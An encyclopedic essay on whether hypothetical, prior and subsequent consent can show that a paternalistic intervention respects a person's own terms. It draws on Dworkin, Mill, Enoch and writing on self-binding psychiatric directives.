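# Hypothetical, prior and subsequent consent as tests of whether an intervention is on a person's own terms

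## Paternalism, consent and the three tests

An *intervention* is an act that affects a person, aims at that person's good and would normally need their consent. People sometimes intervene without the person's agreement at the time and claim that they still acted on the person's own terms. Three kinds of consent can support this claim. *Hypothetical consent* is agreement that the person never gave but would give under stated conditions, such as being awake or informed. *Prior consent* is agreement that the person gave before the act. *Subsequent consent* is acceptance that the person gives after the act, and by which they give up the complaint they could have made. Philosophers have argued over these three tests since the 1970s, mostly in writing about paternalism, and doctors face the same problem whenever a patient cannot speak for herself.

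### What consent does

Many acts are wrong only because the person affected has not consented to them. Taking someone's coat, for example, is theft unless the owner has said you may take it. The legal theorist Heidi Hurd writes that consent turns "a kidnapping into a Sunday drive". David Enoch (2017) quotes her in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* and describes consent as a normative power, which a person uses to change what other people may do to her or with her property.

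Consent is always agreement to another person's doing a particular thing, under a particular description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a man agrees to let a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination. He has agreed to the examination, but not to anything else the physician might do. For his consent to be valid, it must also be informed and voluntary, and he must have the capacity to make the decision.

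Medical ethicists hold that, when nobody else is in severe jeopardy, doctors may not substantially intervene in a capable adult's body without her consent. This applies even if the treatment would help her, the doctors recommend it, and she agreed to it several times before changing her mind. Other rules apply to patients who lack the capacity to decide, including rules that give authority to an advance directive or a proxy.

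Silence can amount to consent where a convention gives it that meaning. A patient who watches a nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has tacitly agreed to the injection. People use "presumed consent" for both tacit and hypothetical consent, though the two are different. A doctor who presumes an unconscious patient's consent might mean that the patient has already agreed, which is a fiction, since no convention gives meaning to her silence. Or the doctor might mean that the patient would agree if she were able to decide, which is a claim about hypothetical consent.

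### Why doing someone good needs a justification

In his 1972 essay *Paternalism*, the American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism roughly as "interference with a person's liberty of action" for reasons that refer exclusively to that person's own welfare, happiness, needs, interests or values. His examples are mostly laws, such as those that require motorcyclists to wear helmets, forbid swimming at a public beach when the lifeguards are off duty, or make people put a fixed share of their income towards retirement.

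Decades later, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Dworkin made the absence of consent part of the definition. On this definition, X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting Z when three conditions hold: (1) Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy; (2) X acts without Y's consent; and (3) X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good. The definition covers lies and withheld information as well as force. The second condition is met whenever Y does not presently consent, whether Y refuses or knows nothing about the act.

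In real cases, concern for the person's own good is rarely the only motive. Dworkin mentions the Rhode Island Supreme Court, which upheld a helmet law on the ground that the public could end up supporting injured riders. He thought the reasoning dubious, but it shows how easily someone can defend a paternalistic rule without mentioning the rider's good.

A kind motive does not settle whether an intervention is permissible. Dworkin notes that the burden of proof could seem to fall on either side, because a paternalistic act interferes with someone, which calls for an excuse, but also tries to benefit them, which normally does not. If the benefit settled everything, it would not matter whether people had asked for it or had it "thrust upon them against their will", but nearly everyone thinks it does matter.

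In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill (1859) held that where an adult's conduct affects only his own interests, other people may only advise him, instruct him, try to persuade him or avoid him. Dworkin finds two arguments behind this. The first is that ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than outsiders do, and care about them more, so outsiders who interfere will usually get it wrong. This supports only a presumption against paternalism, because outsiders occasionally do know better. The second is that a man's way of laying out his life is best, Mill thought, because it is his own, and anyone who forces a better choice on him denies his standing as an independent agent. If he is right, even a wholly successful intervention is wrong in one respect.

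Daniel Groll's *Paternalism and Rights* (2018) tries to explain why an act can be paternalistic even when it violates no property right. In his example, Fatima loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warning that without earplugs she may lose her hearing within the year. Her friend Rob hides her car keys so that she cannot go to a concert. In a variant, Fatima would have to take Rob's car, and he hides his own keys. Rob violates Fatima's property rights only when the keys are hers, yet many readers will call him paternalistic in both cases. Groll argues that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good, and that anyone else needs their authorisation to do so. Surprise parties and presents are permissible because the giver can normally presume this authorisation.

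### Three questions about a person's own terms

The claim that an intervention was on a person's own terms may mean that it was good for her, that it fitted her values, or that she authorised it.

An intervention can benefit a person but conflict with her values and lack her authorisation. For example, a blood transfusion would save the life of a Jehovah's Witness who needs one, but it goes against her faith and she has forbidden it. Some Witnesses, however, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on consent, believe that their religion obliges them to refuse blood but not to avoid receiving it, and they hope that the doctors will override them. Forcing a transfusion on such a patient would save her life without offending her beliefs, but she would still not have authorised it. A person can also authorise something other than what he wants, as when he agrees to eat at a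 friend's favourite restaurant while preferring his own.

An intervention can fit a person's values without that person having authorised it, though the two are easily confused because both seem to come from the person. Nir Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023) distinguishes interveners who judge someone mistaken by that person's own values from those who apply an outside standard. In one of its cases, Mr. R. tells his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Two years later, a riding accident leaves him paralysed from the neck down and dependent on a ventilator. With full decisional capacity, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. An intern wants to refuse because Mr. R. is not thinking in terms of his long-held values. The intern may be right about those values, but Mr. R. told his wife only what he would prefer, and he never told anyone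 to keep him alive over his own objection.

Enoch calls the two concerns nonalienation, which is living in accord with one's deep commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the last say. Prior consent plainly belongs with authorisation, but where hypothetical and subsequent consent belong is disputed.

### The drunk friend's keys

Ruth has spent the evening drinking at Daniel's house and gets up to drive home. Suppose her way home is a private track across her own land and nobody else will be on it, since protecting other people would be reason enough to stop her, whatever she had agreed to. Daniel takes her keys and keeps them when she demands them back. Her demand is a *present refusal*, an objection at the time of the intervention, and it stays the same however we vary the other details of the case.

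In one version, Ruth, sober at six o'clock, told Daniel to take her keys if she drank and to keep them no matter what she said later. When Daniel takes the keys, he acts on her prior consent. Dworkin's example is Odysseus, who commands his men to tie him to the mast before he hears the Sirens and to refuse any later order to free him.

In another version the subject never came up, but Daniel knows Ruth well. She scolds friends who drive after two glasses of wine, and if she were sober she would tell him to take the keys. "If she were sober" is an *idealising condition*, a change imagined in a person before asking what she would agree to. This change is modest, but Dworkin, who was thinking of legislation, imagined a much larger one when he asked what fully rational people would accept as a kind of insurance against their own irrationality and ignorance.

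In another version of the case, Ruth said nothing beforehand and Daniel hardly knows her, but at breakfast she tells him that she doesn't hold it against him. This is subsequent consent. Dworkin had an early form of this idea too, remarking that parents who restrict a child are betting that the child will later see that they were wise. Eric Chwang's *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (2009) developed it into a test for adults as well. On his account, a person who consents afterwards gives up her right to demand compensation, even if she feels no gratitude. *Later endorsement* is the wider term for any favourable judgment she makes of the intervention afterwards.

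The three tests can give different results for the same intervention. Suppose Daniel takes Ruth's car keys one night because he thinks she has drunk too much to drive. She may have told him to do so at six that evening and still be angry at breakfast, because she had drunk less than he thought and resents being treated like a child. Daniel then had her prior consent but does not get her subsequent consent. Alternatively, she may have warned him at six never to touch her keys, but accept what he did when she discovers in the morning that the stream had already washed away the bridge on her route. Hypothetical consent gives no single answer in this second case until someone specifies the idealising conditions, because Ruth would have refused if she were sober, as she did at six, but agreed if she were sober and knew about the bridge.

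### Mill's bridge, and soft and hard paternalism

Ruth's missing bridge is a variation on the best-known example in this literature. In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, with no time to warn him. Mill says that an official, or anyone else who knows of the danger, may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man does not want to fall into the water.

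Hardly anyone objects to grabbing a man who is about to cross a bridge he doesn't know is unsafe, not even Mill, who was as hostile to paternalism as anyone. The man is wrong about the state of the bridge, not about what is worth wanting. He wants to reach the other bank, and the onlooker who grabs him protects that aim rather than replacing it with another. The restraint need last only until someone explains the danger. If the man then condemns it, The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, in its commentary on Mill, holds that the seizure was still justified, provided the onlooker did not know he would object, but that any further interference would be wrong. Enoch retells the story as one of hypothetical consent, because the man would have agreed, or changed his plans, had he known about the bridge. Enoch adds that, as far as he knows, Mill does not put it that way.

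Mill thought that when there is only a danger of harm, not a certainty, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others may warn him but not hold him back. He made exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly. Ruth presumably falls under the last exception if she is drunk enough.

Later writers turned this into a distinction between two positions. *Soft paternalism* is the view that interference is justifiable only when the choice is uninformed or impaired, or while finding out whether it is. *Hard paternalism* is the view that interference is sometimes justifiable even when the choice is informed and unimpaired. In Dworkin's version of the bridge, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would hold him back until it is clear whether he knows about the damage,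 then let him go on even if he means to kill himself. A hard paternalist might keep holding him. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg took the soft position. Richard Arneson (1980) reports in *Mill versus Paternalism* that Feinberg allowed the state to prevent conduct that harms only the agent when the conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is needed.

The vocabulary varies somewhat between writers. The Victorian Web commentary uses "weak" and "strong" for what most writers now call "soft" and "hard" paternalism. Dworkin instead uses "weak" and "strong" to distinguish correcting a person's choice of means from overriding her ends. Seana Shiffrin, whom Groll discusses, does not count the treatment of children or incompetent adults as paternalism.

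Both men hide a friend's car keys, but by this measure Daniel's act is soft paternalism because Ruth is drunk, while Rob's is hard because Fatima is sober and has heard the warnings. The difference affects how much an intervener has to imagine before he can claim hypothetical consent. Daniel only has to imagine Ruth sober. Fatima has no such impairment, so Rob would have to imagine her caring more about her hearing and less about Napalm Death.

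### What the intervener can know in time

Daniel has to decide while Ruth is standing there with her coat on. Of the three kinds of consent, he can check only prior consent before he acts, because it depends on what has already happened. If Ruth told him at six to keep the keys, he can remember it or ask someone who heard. He could still be wrong. Chwang imagines meddlers who convince a surgeon that a patient has agreed to tomorrow's operation when she has refused it. Daniel may also have to judge whether this is the kind of evening Ruth had in mind.

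When he pockets the keys, subsequent consent has not yet been given, so he can only predict it. He will normally know by breakfast whether he was right, but he may never find out. Critics of the test point out that lightning or a car could kill a person before she can consent.

Daniel can only predict hypothetical consent too, and no later event will show for certain whether he predicted correctly. He can ask Ruth in the morning what she would have said, and her answer is evidence. But by then she will have slept, sobered up and lived through the intervention, and he needed to know what a sober Ruth would have told him the night before.

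## What the person would consent to

A woman arrives unconscious at an emergency room and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for a transfusion, and she cannot give it. Hardly anyone thinks they should therefore let her die, and the first explanation that comes to mind is that she would have agreed if she had been awake. Enoch opens his paper on hypothetical consent with this case. Wennberg (2003), in *Modeling Hypothetical Consent*, notes that such arguments go back at least to seventeenth-century political philosophy and now appear in writing on medical paternalism and even in court opinions.

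Enoch uses a second case to answer the objection that the doctors may treat the patient simply because the transfusion will save her life, whatever she would have said. Suppose that the unconscious patient is instead a Christian Scientist with a strong religious commitment against accepting blood. She too has neither consented nor refused, and survival would be just as good for her. Enoch isn't certain that it would be wrong to transfuse her, but he is certain that the two cases differ morally. The natural way to describe the difference is that the first patient would have agreed and the second would not.

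The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described the difference another way, suggesting that if doctors should not transfuse the Christian Scientist, it is because surviving through a transfusion would be bad for her. Enoch disagrees, arguing that the patient's religion may forbid her to accept blood without implying that receiving it would make her life worse, and that she might admit it would make her life better.

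He also makes a modest claim for hypothetical consent, that it could make an act less wrong even when it does not make the act permissible. Actual consent can do this. Someone who thinks boxing is wrong, for example, probably still thinks it worse to punch a person who never agreed to fight.

### Insurance against one's own mistakes

Nobody asks each motorcyclist whether they accept a helmet law, so Dworkin looked for an agreement that people would have reason to make in advance. He argued that because we all know we are sometimes ignorant, weak-willed or irrational, it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" that let others restrain us in certain conditions. Nobody can list every measure beforehand, so the agreement would be almost open-ended, and Dworkin asked what limits fully rational people would put on it.

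Dworkin thought rational people would accept some protection of goods such as health, which people need whatever else they want from life. They would also want protection against dangerous decisions that are hard to reverse, especially those that destroy the ability to make further choices, such as taking certain drugs. Suicide is irreversible too, and people often decide on it in a passing state of fear or depression. Dworkin saw no reason for rational people to accept an absolute ban, but he thought they might agree to an enforced waiting period. He imagined a "Suicide Board" that people would have to talk to but whose approval they would not need.

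These people would also know how ignorant, malicious or stupid lawmakers can be, so they would keep the policy narrow. Dworkin put the burden of proof on the authorities, who must show what harm they expect and how likely it is. If they can reach the same end without restricting liberty, they must do so, even at great expense. What the restriction takes away also matters. Drivers who have to wear seat belts can still drive wherever they like, but a ban on mountaineering could remove something central to a climber's life.

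Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, also imagines people insuring themselves. In his "original position", an imaginary meeting, people choose principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it or what they will care about. They assume that they will be able to manage their own affairs, but they want protection against their own foolish inclinations, and in case they are children, suffer a serious injury or become mentally disturbed. So they authorise others to act for them when they cannot look after their own good, even against their present wishes if necessary.

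Rawls adds that whoever then acts as guardian must follow the person's own "settled preferences and interests", as long as these are not irrational. The guardian may fall back on primary goods, the things a person presumably wants whatever else she wants, only if he doesn't know her preferences and interests. A guardian who knows that an injured man has always given away a tenth of his income should presumably keep giving it away, while one who knows nothing about him should keep the money safe.

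Doctors who know nothing about an unconscious patient are in the second guardian's position. They assume that she wants to live because nearly everyone does. Hypothetical consent and benevolence then support the same treatment, so it is hard to tell which one justifies it. The two support different decisions only when somebody knows that this patient wants something unusual.

The American philosopher Donald VanDeVeer built his test around such differences between people. In *Paternalistic Intervention* (1986), he presumes that it is wrong for friends as well as governments to interfere with a competent adult for her own good. An intervener can overcome this presumption if this particular person would validly consent to the interference, provided she knew the relevant circumstances and nothing substantially impaired her normal capacity to deliberate and choose. It does not matter what a reasonable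 person would want in her place. Daniel may take Ruth's keys if Ruth herself, sober, would agree to it. The test does not justify Rob's interfering with Fatima, because she already meets VanDeVeer's conditions and still wants to go to her concert.

### Choosing the idealising conditions

The main difficulty with all these proposals is deciding how different an intervener may imagine a person to be before asking what she would agree to. Dworkin discusses a driver who is awake, calm and aware of the injury statistics, but who still refuses to wear a seat belt because, for him, the nuisance of fastening it outweighs the risk. Dworkin thinks the driver is weighing things irrationally and that, given ordinary life plans, his calculations would be inconsistent somewhere. On this view, the driver would agree to the seat belt law if he were fully rational.

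Dworkin admits that he doesn't fasten his own seat belt either, but unlike the other driver, he weighs the inconvenience much as everybody else does and then fails to act on his judgment. A law that makes him buckle up enforces his own ranking of safety over convenience, whereas it replaces the other driver's ranking. Dworkin concedes that the case for paternalism is stronger where it carries out a person's own preferences.

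If a man thinks he will float upwards when he jumps out of a window, we hold him back, since he does not want to be hurt. Dworkin tries to extend this reasoning to a driver who won't wear a seat belt, suggesting that the two cases are similar in some ways because the driver would admit after a serious accident that the belt was not such a nuisance. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the jumper is wrong about gravity while the driver has his facts right. The driver's regret after a crash would not prove that he had taken a bad risk, since people also regret sensible bets that they lose. Dworkin accepts that we are more reluctant to allow interference when the disagreement is about values.

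Medical cases show that what a person would consent to can depend on which hypothetical conditions are chosen. Enoch adds a patient who would refuse a transfusion because he is terrified of needles. Enoch stipulates that if both patients were rational, this man would lose his fear and the Christian Scientist would lose her faith. The table shows what each unconscious patient would say about the transfusion under three sets of conditions.

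| Patient | If awake | If awake and calm | If awake and fully rational |
|---|---|---|---|
| No objection to transfusions | Agrees | Agrees | Agrees |
| Afraid of needles | Refuses | Agrees | Agrees |
| Christian Scientist | Refuses | Refuses | Agrees |

If the patients already know what a transfusion is and what will happen without it, more information would not change any of these answers, but it would change the answer of the man on Mill's unsafe bridge.

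A doctor who wants to transfuse everybody can get that result by picking the last column, but it would reflect only his own view that the Christian Scientist's religion is irrational. Dworkin warned that a dispute about what rational people would agree to may be a disguised dispute about values. He was also wary of an older tradition that appealed to a person's "real will". Its defenders argued that making people do what they would do if fully rational does not oppose their will. Dworkin thought Isaiah Berlin had sufficiently exposed the dangers of this argument, and he preferred to admit that paternalism interferes with liberty.

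Joel Feinberg made a related complaint about Rawls's idea that people act autonomously when they act on principles they would consent to as free and equal rational beings. According to Phipps-Morgan's *Autonomy and Paternalism* (2012), Feinberg argued that if autonomy depends on what hypothetical rational people would accept, the actual person's acceptance no longer matters, and nobody can be both autonomous and selfish. Phipps-Morgan concludes that such a standard measures what someone decides more than how they decide. The instruction to follow settled preferences is less open to this complaint, but Rawls exempts irrational preferences, so somebody has to decide which preferences are irrational.

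Pope (2005), in *Monstrous Impersonation*, would abandon consent-based defences of hard paternalism. He thinks that most of them are either incoherent or morally weak, and that the few exceptions ultimately get their force from beneficence. In his view, policymakers should openly weigh the benefits of a restriction against the loss of liberty instead of straining to show that people have "consented". This seems right about the seat belt law. Its defenders can point out that belts prevent serious injuries and barely inconvenience drivers, without pretending that reluctant drivers secretly agree with the law. But weighing benefits cannot explain the difference between the two unconscious patients, who would benefit equally from the transfusion.

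Enoch proposes to choose the conditions in a principled way, by asking why we wanted the actual thing. A thirsty person wants water because it will quench her thirst, and water she would have had in other circumstances won't do that. Colour may be different. A philosopher who says that red things are those that look red faces the objection that white walls look red under a red lamp. She can revise her definition to what looks red to normal observers in good light, provided this still fits her reasons for tying colour to appearances. A defender of hypothetical consent must likewise show that imagined consent serves some purpose for which we value actual consent.

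### A power that nobody has exercised

Many philosophers doubt that hypothetical consent can make an intervention permissible. If consent is a power to change what others may do, someone has to use it before anything changes. If a man takes your bicycle, the fact that you would have lent it to him does not make the taking permissible, because you had the power to permit it and did not use it.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin who wrote on paternalism) said that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, rather than a pale form of one, and Enoch adapts the remark to consent. In the debate about why citizens should obey the state, Edmundson (2011) likewise observes that attempts to count hypothetical agreement as consent have seemed untrue to the core idea that consent is given willingly.

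Enoch accepts that a person who would have consented has not consented. But he says it does not follow that her hypothetical consent is morally irrelevant, since it could matter in some way other than as the exercise of a power. It is harder to show that it does matter, because of another objection.

### The transitivity argument

Suppose we ask why the unconscious patient would have agreed. Presumably she wants to go on living, is afraid of death, and cares about people and projects that she would lose. These already look like good reasons to give her the transfusion, in which case we could leave out the imagined consent and lose nothing. Enoch turns this suspicion into an argument of five lines, which can be put in terms of the patient:

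1. Doctors may transfuse her in virtue of the fact that she would consent if she were awake.
2. She would consent if she were awake in virtue of certain underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. The relation "in virtue of" is transitive. If A holds in virtue of B, and B holds in virtue of C, then A holds in virtue of C.
4. So doctors may transfuse her in virtue of those underlying reasons.
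5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the transfusion.

Line 1 is what the defender of hypothetical consent believes. To reject line 2, he would have to say that nothing explains why the patient would agree. This is implausible, because we chose to imagine her awake, rather than in some other state, so that she could respond to her reasons. Enoch thinks that rejecting line 3 would also be hard to defend without some further explanation. One might be that "in virtue of" changes its meaning during the argument, since bad reasons could cause a patient to agree without justifying anything. But if we imagine people as fully rational, their reasons are presumably good, so this reply is not available.

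The defender could also accept the conclusion and treat hypothetical consent as evidence. Christians who ask "What would Jesus do?" can take the answer as a reliable sign of what is right without thinking that his doing something makes it right. Tom Dougherty suggested to Enoch that some everyday cases may work this way, such as gently touching a sleeping passenger to wake him at the last stop. Enoch wants hypothetical consent to be more than evidence, because actual consent often is.

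Enoch himself accepts the first four lines but denies that the fifth follows. He compares the argument with one about science. Biological facts depend on chemical facts, which depend on physical facts. If the step from line 4 to line 5 were valid, chemistry would explain nothing in biology, which is plainly false. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. The substance's solubility may explain its behaviour in a cell better than its particular structure does, because any other structure that made it soluble would have had the same effect. Philosophers call a property *multiply realisable* when different underlying facts can produce it.

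Hypothetical consent may be multiply realisable too, meaning that different reasons could lead to it. The patient might have agreed out of fear of death, delight in life, duty to her family, blind obedience to doctors, or a wish to finish her philosophy paper. Enoch argues that if doctors may treat her in roughly all and only the cases where she would have agreed, whatever her reason, then the fact that she would have agreed is what matters. We already think of actual consent this way, since a surgeon with valid consent doesn't normally need to approve of the patient's reasons for giving it.

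The reply defeats the step from line 4 to line 5, because a fact can rest on deeper facts and still be what justifies or explains something. But as Enoch says, this shows only that hypothetical consent could matter, and each theory must still show that the person's reasons make no difference under its own idealising conditions. This is believable for "awake" and "informed", since we care only that the man on the bridge would have turned back, not why. It is much less believable for "fully rational", because asking what someone would accept if she were rational already means asking which reasons are good, and those reasons could justify the act directly. Enoch makes an exception for a thin idea of rationality, on which a rational person merely takes effective means to her own ends. His reply therefore suits VanDeVeer's test better than Dworkin's appeal to fully rational policyholders.

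### The believer and the man afraid of needles

It is still unclear whether the different cases of hypothetical consent share the imagined "yes" or something close to it. Enoch approaches this question through five patients. A Christian Scientist and a man afraid of needles each appear twice. In one version the patient is conscious and refuses a transfusion, and in the other the patient is unconscious but would refuse if awake. The fifth patient, an unconscious woman with no objection, serves as a control.

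Enoch thinks doctors may transfuse the control patient and the unconscious man who fears needles. He is unsure about the other three. But he is confident that transfusing the Christian Scientist is morally worse than transfusing the man who fears needles, whether the two objectors are conscious or not.

Their answers if awake do not explain the difference between the patients, since both would refuse, and neither do their answers if fully rational, since both would then agree. Their feelings afterwards do not explain it either, though they look more promising because we can easily picture the anxious man waking up delighted and the Christian Scientist distressed. Enoch points out that her faith may forbid only the transfusion, so that she is happy to find herself alive, and the difference remains. It also remains if the anxious man would be horrified to learn what happened. Hiding the transfusion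 from him would still be much less wrong than hiding it from her.

Enoch's explanation is that her objection runs deeper than his. He borrows from Harry Frankfurt the idea that people have desires about their own desires. The man does not want the needle, but he may also wish that he were less frightened, or at least that his fear would not decide the matter. The Christian Scientist does not want the blood, and she wants to be someone who refuses it. If doctors transfuse her, they attack part of who she is. If the man faints, the main obstacle to treating him is gone, because nobody has to hold him down and he never identified with his fear, but an important obstacle to treating her would remain even if she fainted.

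This is a better way to choose which conditions to imagine. We should imagine whatever changes bring out the desires a person identifies with and set aside those she feels alienated from. We may imagine the anxious man calm, because he would be glad to lose the fear, but we may not imagine the Christian Scientist without her religion. Likewise, Rob may not imagine Fatima without her love of loud music if it is part of how she sees herself. Interveners can still be wrong about which desires are deep, and Enoch says he is not recommending that governments diagnose their citizens' commitments.

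If depth explains the difference, perhaps doctors should ask only what a patient is deeply committed to, and not what she would say. Enoch replies that these questions are nearly the same. A Jehovah's Witness and a Christian Scientist hold different doctrines, and the doctor need not believe either of them. He has a reason to hold back because the commitment is the patient's own and would lead her to refuse. If someone still thinks deep commitments and hypothetical consent compete, Enoch is content for them to choose either.

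Enoch discusses a case, which he credits to Alec Walen, in which a patient's deep commitments conflict with his hypothetical consent. A weak-willed Christian Scientist is as devout as any other, but faced with death he would give in and ask for a blood transfusion. If he is conscious and asks for it, Enoch thinks the doctors should clearly give it to him. If he is unconscious, his deep commitments count against the transfusion, while his hypothetical consent counts in favour. Enoch admits that he does not know what to say about this second version. He suggests that the most plausible view is that this patient differs both from the steadfast believer and from the patient with no objection, so that commitments and hypothetical consent each carry some weight.

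That is weak support for hypothetical consent as something distinct, because it depends on a hesitant judgment about an unusual patient. A reader who would treat him exactly like the steadfast believer can explain both cases by the patients' commitments alone. On either account, though, the original sceptic is wrong that all that matters is how much good the transfusion would do, because what this patient cares about matters too.

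### Nonalienation and sovereignty

Nonalienation, the concern with a person's deep commitments, is thus one reason why actual consent matters. Another is sovereignty, the concern that people make the decisions that are theirs to make. Enoch gives the example of his daughter, who worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. He appreciates her concern, but sometimes he insists, because it is his body and his life. None of his deep commitments is at stake in how salty his dinner is, but if she still keeps the salt, she fails to respect his autonomy, because the decision is his.

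Under Enoch's rule about idealising, hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation, because treating a person as she would want in light of her own commitments respects those commitments. But it cannot serve sovereignty, because if someone has decided to have the salt, it is irrelevant that he would have decided otherwise had he read an article about blood pressure. This explains why hypothetical consent can seem indispensable in some cases and worthless in others.

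Sovereignty may allow some gentle correction. Peter Railton suggested to Enoch the case of a composer who seems to have written a wrong note. An editor who corrects it in her absence arguably respects her authority over her score. If he changes it while she stands beside him insisting that the note is right, he may be able to claim that he is serving her deeper musical commitments, but not that he is respecting her right to decide.

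On Enoch's account, transfusing the conscious man who fears needles violates his sovereignty, while transfusing the conscious Christian Scientist violates hers and also alienates her from her faith. Enoch thinks sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way when patients are unconscious, so treating the anxious man then raises no serious problem, but the believer's commitment still counts against transfusing her. With sex, by contrast, having the last say matters so much that if a person refuses, what she would have agreed to in other conditions cannot make it permissible.

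Politics is closer to sex than to emergency medicine, because people need an actual say in it. A dictator's subjects would have no say even if he governed entirely in line with their deep commitments. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent cannot make political authority legitimate. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to justify a helmet law as an insurance policy that people would have agreed to but never did. Dworkin has a partial answer, because he had in mind laws passed by elected representatives who are understood to be allowed to protect citizens in certain limited ways. Voters do have some say over such laws, but only because they vote, and the hypothetical policy gives them no further say.

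Enoch left open whether nonalienation or sovereignty is the more basic concern. He used the distinction again in a later article in *The Philosophical Review*, arguing that consent matters because autonomy is valuable. In *Autonomy as Non‐alienation, Autonomy as Sovereignty, and Politics*, Enoch (2022) assumes that a life shaped by a person's own values and choices is better for that reason. If so, Pope is partly right, because respecting someone's commitments is one way of doing her good. But nobody can work out what this good requires without finding out what she values, so it doesn't justify interveners in relying on their own idea of a good life.

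### The colleague's book

Japa Pallikkathayil gives an example in which hypothetical consent seems to give the wrong answer even though nobody has refused anything. You want to borrow a book from a colleague who is away. He would gladly lend it if you asked, but if you take it without asking, he will resent it and have grounds for complaint.

Enoch suggests that in such cases we should ask what an ideal advisor, a better-placed version of the person, would want others to do to him as he actually is, rather than what the person would do in better conditions. An advisor who knew how the colleague feels about his books would tell you to leave this one on the shelf. This gives the right result, but someone still has to decide in what ways the advisor is better placed, which brings back the problem of choosing conditions.

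A simpler repair is to be exact about what the colleague would consent to. He would agree to your borrowing the book with his permission, but you are proposing to take it without his permission. When we imagine asking him, we imagine giving him what he cares about, which is being asked, so his "yes" is to a different act. He would not agree to your taking the book without asking. The unconscious patient presumably would agree to a transfusion without being asked, since she would know that nobody could ask her.

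Daniel can make the same mistake with Ruth. If she were sober and he asked politely, she might well hand him her keys. But he needs her to accept his keeping them while she stands in the hall demanding them back, and her willingness to hand them over doesn't show that she would. He could have asked her about this at six o'clock if he had thought of it.

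## What the person agreed to beforehand

Suppose Daniel did think of it, and at six o'clock he asks Ruth what he should do if she gets drunk and tries to drive home. She tells him to take her keys and keep them, however much she shouts. When she demands them back at midnight, he doesn't have to imagine what she would say if she were sober, because she has already told him. Nobody can accuse him of choosing convenient idealising conditions, because he hasn't chosen any. Before he acts, he can also check what she said.

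Prior consent also avoids the objection that nobody has exercised the power to permit the act, since Ruth exercised it at six. Dworkin, who mostly relied on what rational people would agree to, thought that interveners are on "relatively sound ground" when the person has actually asked them to interfere. But Ruth has now made two decisions about her keys. If she should have the last say over them, it isn't obvious why Daniel should follow what she said at six rather than what she is saying now.

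### Permission and self-binding

Most consent is a *permission*, which ends when the person withdraws it. A patient who agrees on Monday to an operation on Thursday can change her mind on Wednesday, and the surgeon then has no more right to operate than if the patient had never agreed. A permission still holds if the person later cannot communicate, as when a patient agrees to a transfusion and then loses consciousness. But it cannot justify overriding a present refusal, because refusing withdraws it. If Ruth gave Daniel only a permission, her demand at midnight cancels it.

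*Self-binding* is consent that a person intends to remain in force even if she later tries to withdraw it. Odysseus gave this kind of consent when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to free him. Dworkin admits that Odysseus may claim, while the Sirens are singing, to have changed his mind, but argues that the crew may ignore this because he wished to guard against just such a change. If the later order cancelled the first, the first would fail in the only situation for which he gave it.

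That explains why Odysseus would want to bind himself, but not what gives him the power to do it. When someone consents, she lifts a duty that other people owe her, such as the duty to leave her keys alone, and she normally keeps the power to reimpose it whenever she likes. To bind herself, she must also be able to give up that power, at least for a while. She might be able to lift the duty without being able to do this. Medical ethicists generally assume that capable adults cannot give up the power where their own bodies are concerned, which is why a capable patient's refusal overrides any earlier agreement. A promise would not be enough either. If Ruth had promised Daniel not to drive, he could reproach her for breaking her word, but friends usually may not force each other to keep promises.

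Mill denied that anyone has this further power without limit. He argued that a man cannot sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the liberty that is our reason for letting him decide what to do with his own life. Dworkin thinks part of this is mistaken, since a man who freely chose slavery might be right that it served his interests. He thinks the main reason to refuse to enforce the contract is to preserve the man's liberty to make future choices. He derives from this a narrow principle that allows paternalism when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. Holding Odysseus to his order easily meets this standard, because he loses his freedom only until the ship has passed the Sirens and would otherwise lose all of it.

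Dworkin's other example is a man who knows he breaks his resolutions when tempted and asks a friend to ignore what he says later. Dworkin treats him like Odysseus, but a tempted man can usually still make decisions, whereas the enchanted Odysseus presumably cannot. Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues (2023) make this difference explicit in *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice*, a review of 50 articles. A *capacity-sensitive* instruction overrides only refusals made without the capacity to decide, while a *capacity-insensitive* one also overrides refusals made with it. They found that many writers never say which kind they mean, and suggest that objections based on Mill's slavery contract apply only to capacity-insensitive instructions.

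### A psychiatric directive step by step

People with bipolar disorder often lose the capacity to decide about treatment during a severe episode and regain it when they recover. Some know from experience that when they are manic they will do themselves enormous damage and refuse help. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that such a person may reasonably prefer to let people she trusts enforce treatment, traumatic though that may be. She can say so in a *self-binding directive*, an advance instruction to treat her in a stated way even if she refuses at the time. Psychiatrists also call this a Ulysses contract.

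*Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues, 2023) compares the Netherlands, Germany, and England and Wales. Only the Netherlands had explicit legal provisions for these directives at the time. Under the Dutch Law on Compulsory Mental Health Care, a person of at least 16 who has mental capacity can write one in consultation with the professional treating her. An independent physician must assess her capacity. The directive must describe the circumstances in which staff are to treat her against her will, give specific instructions about treatment, and set a maximum duration and the conditions under which staff have to stop. When those circumstances arise, staff still need legal authorisation to act on the directive, and getting it can take more than four weeks. By then, a manic person may have lost her savings or her job.

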